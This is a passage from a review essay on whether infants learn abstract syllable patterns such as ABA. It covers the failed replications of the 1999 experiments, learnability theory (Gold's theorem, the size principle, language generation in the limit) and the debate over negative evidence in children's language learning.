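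| Laboratory | Infants | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amsterdam | 22 | 5.22 s | 4.84 s |
| Leiden | 20 | 7.89 s | 8.42 s |
| Nijmegen | 17 | 8.35 s | 7.80 s |
| Utrecht | 37 | 5.72 s | 6.12 s |

Infants in two laboratories looked slightly longer during inconsistent sentences, and infants in the other two did the opposite. The Nijmegen equipment didn't shuffle the test sentences, and the Leiden equipment lost the last three trials for ten infants. These problems could have obscured a difference, but they affected only 27 of the 96 infants. The Utrecht laboratory, which had neither problem and tested the most infants, found a difference of only 0.4 seconds.

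### "No evidence" and "evidence of no effect"

A non-significant difference can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. Geambașu and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than another.

Suppose that two of four infants look longer during inconsistent sentences in one experiment, and thirty of sixty do in another. Neither result is statistically significant. If there is no effect, each infant has a 1/2 chance of looking longer during inconsistent sentences. If there is an effect, say the chance is 3/4. For the four infants, the probability of a given sequence of two who look longer and two who don't is (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625, with no effect and (3/4)² × (1/4)², or 0.035, with an effect. The Bayes factor is about 1.8 in favour of no effect, which is almost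 no evidence. For the sixty infants it is (4/3)³⁰, or about 5,600, which is overwhelming evidence against an effect of that size.

The Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the alternative hypothesis predicts. If it predicted a 55% chance instead of 75%, the data from the same sixty infants would give a Bayes factor of only about 1.35. Evidence against a large effect may therefore be very weak evidence against a small one.

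By convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 counts as anecdotal evidence and one between 3 and 10 as moderate. Geambașu and colleagues obtained 3.08 in favour of no effect, which is barely moderate, and 1.70 in a version of their analysis with more terms. Their estimate of the effect had a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.84 seconds. This interval excludes the original 1.75 seconds but still allows a preference of half a second. They conclude that the infants were unable to use algebraic rules, which is more than these results support.

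### ManyBabies 3

ManyBabies 3, by Visser and colleagues, was large enough to test for much smaller effects. Simulations before the study suggested that 400 infants would give a 93% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. The laboratories tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months, of whom 650 remained after exclusions. The infants came from 16 countries and had 33 primary languages. One laboratory used two methods, so the 30 laboratories contributed 31 samples. This too was a registered report, and the analysts wrote their code with the labels for consistent and inconsistent trials scrambled.

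Visser and colleagues kept the design of the second 1999 experiment but replaced the syllables, because the original ones included English sounds that many of the infants would not know. A male speaker recorded new syllables made of sounds common to many languages, and the researchers gave them all the same length and pitch. Infants heard sentences such as "ma fu ma" or "ma fu fu", and then "lo ni lo" and "lo ni ni". The A and B syllables in a sentence never shared a consonant or a vowel, as they had in eleven of the sixteen original familiarization sentences, so the new patterns should have been easier to hear.

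The infants showed no preference. In the main analysis, the 95% interval for the difference in looking time ran from about 3% more during inconsistent sentences to about 2% more during consistent ones. In 1999, infants looked between 31% and 43% longer during inconsistent sentences.

The Bayes factor was 29.72 in favour of no effect, but it depends on an alternative hypothesis that treated every effect size as equally plausible, including effects much larger than any infant study has found. Such a vague alternative predicts almost any realistic result badly, which makes "no effect" look better by comparison. The narrow interval is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that hypothesis.

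Age, exposure to several languages and testing method did not affect the result. By contrast, Kovács and Mehler (2009) had reported that bilingual twelve-month-olds could learn AAB and ABA at once, while monolinguals learned only AAB. The ManyBabies infants heard only one pattern, however, so their results don't directly contradict that study.

In 30 of the 31 samples, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the exception had 15 infants with usable data. A 5% false-positive rate would produce about one or two such exceptions on average among 31 samples, even if no infant learned anything. The differences among the samples were also no larger than chance would produce.

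Visser and colleagues then checked several ways in which they might have missed an effect. They found no effect in the first four test trials, when infants are freshest, or among 31 infants who had heard four minutes of familiarization instead of two because of a technical error. They also found none among the English-learning seven-month-olds tested with the headturn procedure, who most closely matched the original infants. But there were only 19 of those, so this comparison is no more powerful than the original experiment.

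ManyBabies 3 found some evidence that infants do not simply prefer sentences with an immediate repeat, but it was too weak to rule out such a preference (the Bayes factor was only about 2). Geambașu and colleagues also found no sign of one.

Wagner and colleagues retested 86 of the ManyBabies infants six months later, when they were 11 to 18 months old. They found no evidence of rule learning at either age, and only very weak evidence that infants who favoured one kind of sentence in the first test favoured it again in the second. Consistent scores would have suggested that infants really differed from one another, even though their average preference was zero. The lack of consistency may mean that the measure mostly records noise, but infants' preferences could also have changed in six months.

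### Explaining the null results

One explanation is that the 1999 finding was a false positive, though chance alone could not have produced it. If the pattern had made no difference, the probability that at least 15 of 16 infants would look longer during inconsistent sentences in each of two experiments, and all 16 in a third, would be about one in a trillion. Even many unpublished failures would not make that result likely.

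So if the infants had not learned the pattern, something systematic must have produced the preference. A flaw in the recordings is unlikely, since Geambașu and colleagues used the same recordings and found no effect. The cause would have to be how the original team ran the sessions, scored them or chose which infants to include, and neither replication team identifies such a fault. If this explanation is right, further large studies with syllables will find no effect, even with English-learning infants and the original sounds.

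Another explanation is that infants have the ability but the replications failed to bring it out. Geambașu and colleagues suggest that their Dutch infants may have spent the two minutes attending to individual syllables because the English sounds were new to them. But one of Geambașu's earlier experiments used synthetic Dutch syllables with seven-month-olds and also found no rule learning. Visser and colleagues raise the possibility that infants have changed since the 1990s. For example, two minutes may be too short for infants today.

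ManyBabies 3 tested hundreds of infants but used only one set of syllables. *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), a blog post by a member of a sister project, discusses a different null result and points out that a study with one set of stimuli has a stimulus sample of one, however many babies take part. The post also cites research on multi-laboratory studies in which results varied little between populations but a great deal between procedures. On this view, the close agreement among the ManyBabies laboratories is to be expected, because they all played the same sounds.

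Visser and colleagues reply that a rule such as ABA is supposed to apply to any items the infant can tell apart, so an effect that disappears whenever someone records new syllables is hard to reconcile with the general ability that Marcus and colleagues described. This is a good argument against the claim that infants readily learn such rules from any speech. It is a weaker argument against the claim that they can learn them under favourable conditions, since a general ability can still depend on attention, and a dull recording may not hold an infant's attention. But defenders of this second claim need to say in advance which conditions are favourable. The best candidate from the meta-analysis was "meaningful materials", and natural syllables count as meaningful.

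The most useful test would be to play the original recordings to a large group of English-learning seven-month-olds. A clear preference for inconsistent sentences would suggest that the other replications had changed something important. The Dutch study used the original recordings but did not test English-learning seven-month-olds. ManyBabies 3 tested 19 such infants, but with different recordings.

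The remaining explanation is that looking time is too poor a measure. McMillan and colleagues separate two ways in which this could be true. One is that the measure is unreliable, meaning that the same infant gives different results on different occasions. Looking time does seem unreliable for individual infants, and an earlier ManyBabies project found little consistency when it tested babies twice. But unreliability mostly adds random error, which averages out over hundreds of infants. It would also have made the interval in ManyBabies 3 wide, when in fact it was narrow.

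The same measure, looking time, also picked up other effects. Infants in ManyBabies 3 looked for about 7.5 seconds on the first test trial and about 5 on the last, a decline the analysis easily detected. The first ManyBabies project used the same methods in 67 laboratories and found that infants prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies, so looking time can reveal a group preference.

The more serious worry is whether looking time reflects what the researchers want to know. The average difference in looking time could be zero even if infants noticed the pattern, either because they had no preference or because some preferred the familiar pattern and others the new one. If this split depended on age or testing method, ManyBabies 3 should have found a moderating effect, and it didn't. A split among infants of the same age in the same laboratory would be harder to detect.

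If validity is the problem, measures other than looking time should show that infants detect the pattern.

The replications are strong evidence against a large, reliable preference like the one reported in 1999. Mainly because of the validity problem, they do not show that infants cannot detect ABA.

### Brain responses to ABA shapes

Bettoni, Bulf and colleagues (2026), in *Neural entrainment to visual rules in infant and adult brain*, looked for learning while it was happening. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 27 nine-month-olds and 30 adults as they watched two minutes of shapes in ABA order, at six shapes, or two triplets, per second. The brain tends to respond in step with a regular stimulus, so a peak in the recording at six cycles per second shows that it is registering the individual shapes, and a peak at two cycles per second that it is registering something that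 recurs with every triplet.

Infants had a stronger response than adults at the triplet rate, both over the visual areas at the back of the head and at the front. When tested with new shapes, the infants looked longer at ABB than at ABA, but only in the third pair of trials. The adults correctly judged which sequences were familiar 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

Bettoni and colleagues conclude that infants have an advantage over adults in extracting such patterns. The triplet response is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because infants saw only ABA triplets during the two minutes, with no comparison sequence such as ABC. The third shape in each triplet repeats one that appeared a third of a second earlier. A weaker response to repeated stimuli, which Bouchon and colleagues describe, would therefore produce a rhythm at the triplet rate even if infants had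 not represented a rule.

If the response reflects learning, we would also expect it to grow. The paper's abstract reports that it did, but in the detailed results the triplet response at the back of the infants' heads fell steadily over the two minutes, and the response at the front stayed level. Infants with a stronger response in the first minute later showed a larger novelty preference, while those with a stronger response in the second minute showed a smaller one. Together the two measures accounted for 55% of the variation in preference. That figure is very high for noisy infant data and comes from about 23 infants, so a larger study would probably find a lower one.

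The behavioural test compared ABA with ABB, so infants could pass it just by noticing an immediate repeat, as in the first two 1999 experiments. Together with the newborn studies, these recordings are better evidence that infants are sensitive to immediate repeats from early on than that they learn ABA.

ManyBabies researchers are now running versions of the rule-learning task that measure blood oxygen in the brain and pupil size. If those measures differ between consistent and inconsistent sentences while looking times do not, infants detect a difference that their looking times don't show. If those measures show no difference either, it will be much harder to argue that infants have the ability and the looking-time method is at fault.

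## Positive evidence: how examples alone can single out a rule

### The subset problem

A learner who settles on the rule "any three syllables" will never hear an ABA sentence that contradicts it. This is called the subset problem, because the sentences the right rule allows are a subset of those the wrong rule allows. A learner whose rule is too narrow can be corrected by examples. For instance, "li na li" refutes the rule "ABA sentences that begin with 'ga'".

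*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes the same difficulty in real languages. A child learning English might accept every English sentence plus some with the verb first, such as "Kicked Mary the boy". Everything the child hears would fit this larger language. Children still end up with English, apparently without much correction.

One remedy is to always guess the narrowest rule that fits the examples, a strategy the linguists Manzini and Wexler called the Subset Principle. If the only candidates are ABA, ABB, AAB and "any three syllables", a single ABA sentence is enough to pick out ABA, because it is the narrowest rule that fits. The strategy is harder to apply when there are infinitely many candidates, or when one of them is the list of sentences heard so far, which is always the narrowest fit.

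### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that for some infinite collections of languages, no strategy can learn every language in the collection from positive examples alone. In his model, a language is a set of sentences. The learner knows which languages are possible and hears sentences from one of them, one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats. Every sentence of the language turns up eventually. After each sentence, the learner guesses a language. The learner succeeds if every guess from some point on is correct, which Gold called identification in the limit.

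ABA sentences can illustrate the proof. Suppose there are infinitely many made-up words, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let L₂ be the ABA sentences that use only the first two words, L₃ those that use only the first three, and so on. Let L∞ be all ABA sentences. Each language in the series contains the one before, and L∞ contains them all.

Suppose some learner could identify every one of these languages. We play it all the sentences of L₂ repeatedly until it guesses L₂, then all the sentences of L₃ until it guesses L₃, and so on. If at some stage the learner never makes the expected guess, we keep playing that stage's sentences forever, and it has failed to identify that language. If it makes the expected guess at every stage, it never settles on one guess. But the sentences it has heard are then exactly those of L∞, so it has failed to identify L∞.

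The result depends on the infinite language L∞. *A Study on Learnability for Rigid Lambek Grammars* (Bonato, 2006) describes a learner that always guesses that the language contains only the sentences it has heard so far. This learner identifies every finite language because it eventually hears every sentence. Adding a single infinite language to the collection of all finite languages makes it unlearnable.

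Many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem to mean that children need either correction or inborn knowledge of which languages are possible. Some critics replied that children could drop a rule when the sentences it predicts don't turn up. Johnson points out that this reply doesn't work against Gold, because the theorem covers every way of getting from sentences to guesses, including that one.

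The better reply is that children don't face Gold's task. In his proof, the order of the sentences depends on the learner's guesses, and each new word appears only after the learner has guessed a language without it. Gold's learner must still arrive at exactly the right language, whereas a child only has to learn from ordinary speech and end up speaking much as other people do. Gold's model also has no probabilities, so hearing a million ABA sentences and no others doesn't count as evidence against a broader rule.

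Gold's standard is more lenient than real life in that it sets no deadline. Johnson cites an estimate that children acquire their language after about 4.3 million sentences. If Gold's learner had a deadline, it could fail with just two overlapping languages, because every sentence before the deadline might belong to both. Children learn within a few years, so their circumstances must be much more favorable than Gold's worst case. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that causes no problems for actual calculators.

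The theorem also has little bearing on an infant choosing among a handful of patterns. Dana Angluin's 1980 work implies that a learner can identify any finite collection of languages in the limit.

### The size principle

If the examples are a random sample of what the rule allows, the sentences that never appear are also evidence about the rule. Sixteen ABA sentences in a row would be extremely unlikely if any three syllables were allowed.

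The first 1999 experiment used eight syllables, which form 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible triples. Of these, 8 × 7 = 56 are ABA sentences, because B must differ from A. If every sentence a rule allows is equally likely, the probability of hearing "ga ti ga" is 1/56 under ABA and 1/512 under "any three syllables". The sentence is therefore 512/56, or about 9.1, times more probable under ABA.

Each further example multiplies ABA's advantage by the same amount. After the sixteen different sentences that the infants heard, the advantage is roughly 9.1 to the sixteenth power, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁵. By Bayes' rule, a learner's final odds in favour of ABA are the initial odds times this number. A learner who began by thinking the broad rule a million times more likely than ABA would now favour ABA by more than two billion to one.

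This is the size principle. Among rules that fit the examples, each new example favors those that allow fewer sentences. The principle depends on how the examples are chosen. If somebody draws triples from all 512 and says whether each follows the rule, "ga ti ga" is equally likely to come up whatever the rule is, so a "yes" gives the narrower rule no advantage.

Young children seem to use the principle when they learn words. In experiments by Xu and Tenenbaum, children who heard a new word for one Dalmatian sometimes took it to mean dogs in general, while those who heard it for three different Dalmatians took it to mean Dalmatians.

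### Why the list beats ABA

The same arithmetic favours a hypothesis narrower than ABA, that the language consists of exactly the sixteen sentences heard. Each sentence has a probability of 1/16 under this hypothesis and 1/56 under ABA, so every example favours the list by a factor of 3.5. After sixteen examples, the ratio is about 500 million to one. Yet a learner who adopted the list would reject new ABA sentences such as "wo fe wo", and even "ga li ga", which uses only familiar syllables.

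Something other than size must therefore count in favour of ABA. A natural candidate is simplicity, which Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, measure by description length. The learner looks for the rule that minimises the combined length of the rule and the sentences heard, encoded using that rule. An optimal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a sentence of probability p. A broad rule is short to state but needs more bits for each sentence, while a list of the sentences heard takes longer to state but needs fewer bits for each one.

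The table below applies this to the sixteen sentences, using an arbitrary figure of ten bits for stating a pattern like ABA. Writing out the list takes nine bits per sentence, three for each syllable.

| Hypothesis | Sentences allowed | Bits to state it | Bits for the 16 sentences | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any three syllables | 512 | 10 | 144 | 154 |
| ABA | 56 | 10 | 93 | 103 |
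| Bare list | 16 | 144 | 64 | 208 |
| ABA, with A and B from separate sets | 16 | 18 | 64 | 82 |

ABA now scores better than both the broad rule and the bare list, but worse than the hypothesis in the last row. In the 1999 sentences, A and B each came from their own set of four syllables, and this hypothesis adds that restriction to ABA. It allows exactly the same sixteen sentences as the list, and stating it takes only eight bits more than ABA, one to assign each syllable to a set. So a learner guided by size and simplicity should conclude that "wo" cannot occur in the language.

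Infants may settle on ABA only once they hear the test sentences. "Wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe" both contain new syllables, so hearing either one rules out the list and the restricted rule. If the infant is still considering the more general hypotheses, the remaining choice is between ABA and "any three syllables", and ABA is clearly the better explanation. Otherwise the infant needs some prior reason to ignore the restricted rule. For example, infants might already know that languages rarely limit a position to four particular syllables.

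### Gerken's tests with infants

In *Decisions, decisions*, Gerken (2005) tested whether infants prefer a narrower rule when their examples fit one. She played nine-month-olds two minutes of speech made from four sentences. One group heard sentences with varied endings ("le le di", "wi wi je", "ji ji li" and "de de we"), while the other heard sentences that all ended in "di" ("le le di", "wi wi di", "ji ji di" and "de de di"). Half of each group heard ABA versions instead, such as "le di le".

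The sentences in the second set follow both AAB and the narrower rule "AA, then 'di'". With eight syllables, AAB allows 56 sentences and the narrower rule allows seven. Each example therefore favours the narrower rule by a factor of eight, and four examples favour it by 4,096 to one.

Gerken then compared new AAB sentences ("ko ko ba") with new ABA sentences ("ba ko ba"). In a second experiment, another group heard the "di" sentences and was tested on sentences that combined new A syllables with "di" ("ko ko di" and "ko di ko").

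| Familiarization | Test sentences | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varied B syllables | All syllables new | 13.51 s | 10.14 s |
| B always "di" | All syllables new | 10.74 s | 10.18 s |
| B always "di" | New A syllables, B still "di" | 9.33 s | 6.25 s |

The infants who heard varied sentences preferred new sentences with the same pattern. Those who heard only "di" sentences showed no clear preference unless the test sentences contained "di". Gerken concluded that the second group had learned where "di" goes but not the AAB or ABA pattern.

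This fits the size principle imperfectly. An infant could tell "ko ko di" from "ko di ko" by noticing that "di" comes last, without noticing the repeat. The rule "ends in 'di'" allows 64 sentences, more than AAB does, so the size principle gives no reason to prefer it. The infants may have found a constant syllable more noticeable than a repeat, as the adults in Gervain and Endress's study did.

The statistics are also weak. Each group had sixteen infants, and the difference between the two groups in the first experiment was not reliable (p = 0.11). The infants preferred consistent sentences, whereas those in the 1999 study preferred inconsistent ones. Gerken also mentions in a footnote that a pilot study with seven-month-olds failed to replicate the 1999 result for AAB and ABB using all sixteen sentences.

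In a follow-up study, *Infants use rational decision criteria for choosing among models of their input*, Gerken (2010) compares the infant to someone who sees the numbers 80, 10, 200, 30 and 120. "Divisible by 10" is a better guess than "divisible by 2" until a 58 appears. Eighteen nine-month-olds heard two minutes of sentences ending in "di", with three sentences that had other endings mixed in near the end. They now listened longer to new sentences that followed the general pattern. Eighteen others, who heard two minutes of Andean music and then the same last five sentences, had no reliable preference.

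Three counterexamples apparently made the infants switch to the broader rule, and the last five sentences were not enough to teach it by themselves. Gerken takes this as evidence that infants weigh several possible rules, but acknowledges that they might instead hold one rule at a time and replace it when it fails. The comparison also relies on the earlier "di" group, which she had tested for a different study, and all the groups were small. Visser and colleagues' infants showed no preference, although they heard varied sentences like those that produced learning here.

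Other work suggests that infants do not reason ideally from everything they have heard. *Infant Learning is Influenced by Local Spurious Generalizations* (2016) builds on a finding that eleven-month-olds can learn a rule about the consonants in a word from four examples. They had trouble when pairs of words also shared something accidental, such as both containing "p" and "t". In the 2016 experiment, infants heard a random list of 24 words with a few such coincidences, and again showed no sign of learning the rule. An ideal learner would have used the rest of the list to dismiss the coincidences.

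### Frank and Tenenbaum's models

In *Three ideal observer models for rule learning in simple languages*, Frank and Tenenbaum (2011) applied the size principle to many of these experiments. An ideal observer model calculates what someone would conclude by making full use of the evidence. In their models, a rule limits each position in a sentence to a particular syllable or to the same syllable as another position, or leaves it open to any syllable.

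This vocabulary avoids the problem of the list because it cannot express a list or a rule like "one of these four syllables". For the 1999 sentences, the narrowest rule it can express is that the third syllable equals the first. For Gerken's "di" sentences, the narrowest is that the second syllable equals the first and the third is "di". In both cases, the size principle then selects the rule the infants seemed to learn.

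The simplest of the three models has no adjustable settings and always finds the right rule. The second adds a setting for faulty memory so that it can reproduce how infants' success varies across experiments. The third can learn several rules from a mixed set of examples.

Endress objected in 2013 that people prefer rules that stand out, whether or not they are narrower. After hearing human syllables in an AAB or ABB pattern, people in his experiment mostly chose human syllables that broke the pattern over monkey calls that followed it. He also explained Gerken's result more simply. If infants expect test sentences to match every regularity they have noticed, then after the "di" sentences, "ko ko ba" and "ba ko ba" both break at least one, so infants have no reason to prefer either.

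Frank (2013), in *Throwing out the Bayesian baby with the optimal bathwater*, replies that the monkey calls show only that size is not the sole influence on people's choices. He adds that Endress's explanation of the "di" result leaves open which regularities infants notice. For instance, they could have noticed that every sentence ended in "di", "je", "li" or "we". The criticism is fair, but Frank and Tenenbaum's models avoid that rule only because their vocabulary doesn't include it.

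Varying the number of examples, which Gerken's experiments did not do, could test the two accounts against each other. Under the size principle, the preference for the narrower rule should grow eightfold with each "di" sentence, from 8 to 1 after one sentence to 4,096 to 1 after four. If infants simply notice whatever stands out, there is no particular reason to expect that rate of growth.

### When any computable rule is allowed

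Hsu and colleagues review results for a learner with an unrestricted vocabulary. It considers every rule that a computer program could express and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. They assume that a computable probabilistic process produces the sentences, which rules out the adversarial orderings that Gold allowed, but the sentences don't have to be independent.

Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that such a learner's predictions become accurate. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the language, the learner's expected squared errors over an endless stream of speech add up to at most about 0.35 × K. Chater and Vitányi derived a similar limit in 2007 for the total probability that the learner gives to ungrammatical next words, which is expected to be at most about 1.44 × K. For a language with a 10,000-bit program, the learner would be expected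 to make at most about 14,400 ungrammatical guesses in an infinite conversation, so its rate of such errors has to fall towards zero.

This solves the subset problem for such a learner. For example, English allows "He's taller than she is" but not "He is taller than she's". A grammar without the restriction on contracting "is" is shorter, but it assigns probability to sentences that never occur. Each time the context occurs, the grammar with the restriction encodes what people say slightly more briefly, and eventually the total reduction exceeds the length needed to state the restriction.

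The theorem guarantees little about actual children. No computer can carry out the ideal learner's calculation exactly, and the limit on total errors doesn't determine when the errors stop. Hsu and Chater (2010) therefore estimated how much input a learner would need in practice. They compared pairs of grammars that differed in one restriction, and used collections of real speech and writing to calculate when the restriction would shorten the description of the input by more than it lengthened the grammar. Their estimates ranged from months of input to more than a lifetime's. If speakers reliably know the restrictions that would take longest to learn, they must be relying on something besides these statistics.

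The program in Yang's (2017) *One Model for the Learning of Language* builds rules from a few basic operations, such as joining two lists or taking the first item of one, and prefers short rules that make the examples probable. It often needed only five to ten examples to learn simple artificial languages, such as strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's.

Yang's program also shows when learning a rule is better than memorizing a list. It learned languages in which the first item of a string determined the last, with a varying item in between. When there were only a few possible middle items, it memorized the strings. When there were many, the list of strings became too long, and it learned the link between first and last instead. Similarly, Gómez found in 2002 that eighteen-month-olds noticed such a link only when the middle word came from a large set of 24. By this reasoning, infants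 should learn ABA more readily from many different sentences than from many repetitions of a few.

### Generating sentences without identifying the rule

Recent theory keeps Gold's harsh conditions, with sentences in any order and no probabilities, but changes the learner's task. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) ask the learner to produce a new sentence of the language at each step instead of naming the language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every sentence it produces is valid and not one it has already heard. They proved that this is possible for every collection of infinite languages that can be arranged in a list, including collections for which Gold's task is impossible.

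Suppose a learner has heard only ABA sentences and is unsure whether the rule is ABA or "any three syllables". A new ABA sentence is valid either way, so the learner can safely produce one without knowing which rule is right. More generally, the learner can safely produce any new sentence that belongs to every candidate language consistent with the examples. For example, if the candidates are sequences of evenly spaced whole numbers that go on forever, and the learner has seen 7 and 10, then 13 must also belong. The learner can produce 13 without knowing the spacing or where the sequence starts.

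In some collections, the consistent candidates (those that contain every example so far) have no new sentence in common, so the general proof instead uses a fixed ordering of the candidates. A consistent candidate is "critical" if it is a subset of every consistent candidate before it in that order.

The true language eventually becomes critical and stays so. Any earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of it is missing some sentence, and is eliminated when that sentence appears. There are only finitely many earlier candidates, so all of those are eventually eliminated. Of any two critical candidates, the later one is contained in the earlier one. The learner therefore searches more of the list with each example and produces a new sentence from the last critical candidate it finds. Once the true language is critical and the search has reached it, that candidate is either the true language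 or part of it, so the sentence is valid even though the learner never finds out which of the two it is.

When there are finitely many candidate languages, a fixed number of different examples, in any order, is enough to generate new valid strings. No fixed number is guaranteed to identify the language, even with only two candidates, if one contains the other, because examples from the narrower language never rule out the broader one.

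However, the learner may produce only a small part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives the example of a learner that produces only strings of even length when every string is allowed. It makes no mistakes but misses infinitely many valid strings. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) reports that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own algorithm can produce a vanishingly small share of the language, and that other algorithms can guarantee a fixed positive share. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) allows some of the examples to be wrong. With k candidate languages, a learner can still succeed if the long-run share of wrong examples is below 1/k, which is a third for three candidates.

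Generating is easier than identifying because the learner never has to reject anything. A learner that answers "ga ti ga, li na li" with "wo fe wo" is right whether the rule is ABA or "any three syllables", even if it can't tell whether "wo fe fe" fits the rule. A language model that continues "wo fe" with "wo" is also only generating. The infants in the 1999 study instead had to react differently to a sentence that broke the pattern.

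## Negative evidence: correction, missing forms and what learners make of them

Children learn to reject bad sentences as well as produce good ones, and the simplest way to learn which are bad would be for somebody to tell them. Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether this happens. The argument mixes the questions of whether children receive correction, whether they use it, and whether they need it. A child could receive correction and ignore it, or use it without needing it.

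### Whether children receive correction

In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon examined transcripts of three children talking with their parents. They checked whether parents approved of grammatical sentences and disapproved of ungrammatical ones, and whether parents understood grammatical sentences better, since being misunderstood would give a child a reason to change a sentence. They found no sign of either. Parents mostly reacted to whether what the child said was true. When one of the children, Eve, said of her mother, "He a girl", her mother answered, "That's right".

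Hirsh-Pasek and others confirmed in 1984 that parents seldom correct grammar outright, but found that adults repeated ill-formed sentences more often than well-formed ones. *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors*, a large study of transcribed conversations, found that caregivers were more likely to acknowledge an utterance, for example with "okay" or "yeah", if it was grammatical. A clarification request such as "what?" or "huh?" hints that the utterance was ungrammatical. Psychologists call this feedback noisy because parents give each kind of response to both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, only at different rates.

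Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, studied a more specific response, the reformulation, in which an adult says what the child seems to have meant, but in the conventional form. They analysed conversations with five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. For example, a French two-year-old who wanted to say that a truck had tyres said "il a des neus le camion". The mother replied, "Oui, il a des pneus", and the child then said "pneus".

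Adults reformulated children's errors significantly more often than they repeated error-free utterances. They reformulated errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and sentence structure at similar rates, and did so more often with younger children. Before three and a half, children hear a reformulation after roughly 40% to 60% of their errors.

These results are consistent with Brown and Hanlon's. The French mother began her correction with "Oui", so anyone counting approval and disapproval would have recorded approval of an ungrammatical sentence.

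### Whether children use it

Gary Marcus, who led the 1999 infant experiments, argued in *Negative evidence in language acquisition* (1993) that noisy feedback is too weak to be of much use. He calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably certain that it was ungrammatical.

An example with invented rates shows why the number is so large. Suppose parents repeat 20% of ill-formed sentences and 12% of well-formed ones. A child says the same sentence ten times, and the parent repeats it twice. Each repeat is 20/12 times more probable if the sentence is ill-formed, but each of the eight other replies is 88/80 times more probable if it is well-formed. If the child started with even odds, the odds that the sentence is ill-formed are now only 1.3 to 1. After a hundred attempts and twenty repeats, they would be about 13 to 1.

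Children could gather evidence much faster if, instead of judging whole sentences, they pooled the responses to the hundreds of different sentences that can contain "goed". But they would then have to work out what each response was about, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. A "huh?" after "We goed to the shop" might be about the verb or the pronunciation, or the listener might not have heard over background noise.

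Reformulations largely avoid this problem. If the parent says, "You went to the shop?", the meaning is the same and only one content word has changed, so the child can see where the error was. Chouinard and Clark also report signs that children pay attention to reformulations. Children repeated the corrected element in their next turn, said "yeah" or "uh-huh" before going on, took up new information from the reformulation, and objected when the adult had misunderstood them.

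Those are reactions within a conversation, though, and a child who says "pneus" now may say "neus" again tomorrow. In longitudinal records of two common syntactic errors, more frequent recasts, which are corrected repetitions of this kind, predicted less grammatical speech later on, whereas corrections that worked should predict more. Parents may recast most when a child is struggling, so the finding doesn't mean that recasts do harm. An experiment that withheld one kind of response from some children for years could settle the matter, but it would be unethical.

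### Whether children need it

Marcus also argued that no known kind of noisy feedback can be necessary for learning a language. Researchers had found none that all children receive, at all ages, for all types of error, yet children learn their language anyway. Chouinard and Clark's evidence doesn't overturn this argument because, although the adults they studied responded to every type of error, the five children were learning only two European languages. A claim that children need reformulations would have to hold wherever children learn to talk.

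Marcus also suspected that some of the feedback was an artifact of how researchers classified replies. Nearly everything parents say is grammatical, so when a parent repeats a child's sentence exactly, the sentence was nearly always grammatical, even if the parent has no intention of teaching. A child who assumes that adults speak correctly could still take an exact repetition as a sign that the sentence was fine. This is closer to positive evidence than to correction, because the useful information is that an adult said the sentence.

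Marcus concluded that children must unlearn their errors through internal mechanisms. One candidate is blocking, a rule by which an existing word prevents the use of a regular form with the same meaning. A child with this rule could drop "goed" after hearing "went", without being corrected. The same idea, applied to whole constructions, is one of the two main accounts of how children learn from forms they don't hear.

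### Entrenchment and preemption

Children who have learned that they can say both "the water is boiling" and "Dad boiled the water" sometimes extend the pattern too far and say things like "Mom laughed the baby", but they eventually stop. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) describes the two explanations for why they stop, which researchers have debated for about forty years.

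According to the entrenchment account, every use of "laugh" in another construction, such as "the baby laughed", "he laughed at me" or "she made me laugh", is evidence against "she laughed me". According to the preemption account, "she made me laugh" is much stronger evidence than the other two, because it expresses the meaning that "she laughed me" would have had and the speaker used it instead.

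The two accounts differ in how much a learner can infer from each sentence. In the transcripts that Wang and colleagues used, "laugh" occurs 1,781 times as a verb, and 99 of those are of the "made me laugh" kind. If "she laughed me" were allowed and speakers chose it half the time to express that meaning, the probability of hearing "made me laugh" all 99 times would be one half to the power of 99, which is effectively zero. For "smile", which has only 15 such sentences, the probability would still be only 1 in 32,768.

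Other uses of "laugh" are weaker evidence because most describe situations in which nobody would have wanted the missing form. If one use in a hundred would otherwise have been like "she laughed me", the probability of hearing none in 1,781 uses would be about one in 60 million. That is still strong evidence, but it takes many more sentences, and learners may never hear a rare verb often enough to gather much of it.

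Preemption therefore makes better use of few examples, but the learner has to know what the speaker meant. Studies of ordinary speech can hardly separate preemption from entrenchment, because verbs that often appear in "made me laugh" sentences also tend to be frequent overall. In artificial-language experiments published in 2025, Samara and others found that adults and children restricted their generalizations by preemption and not by entrenchment.

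### Removing the preemptive sentences

With a language model, researchers can change the learner's whole experience. Wang and colleagues trained models on about 26 million words of transcribed conversations between English-speaking children and their caregivers. They first reduced verbs to their basic form, changing both "laughed" and "laughing" to "laugh", so that the models could combine the evidence from them.

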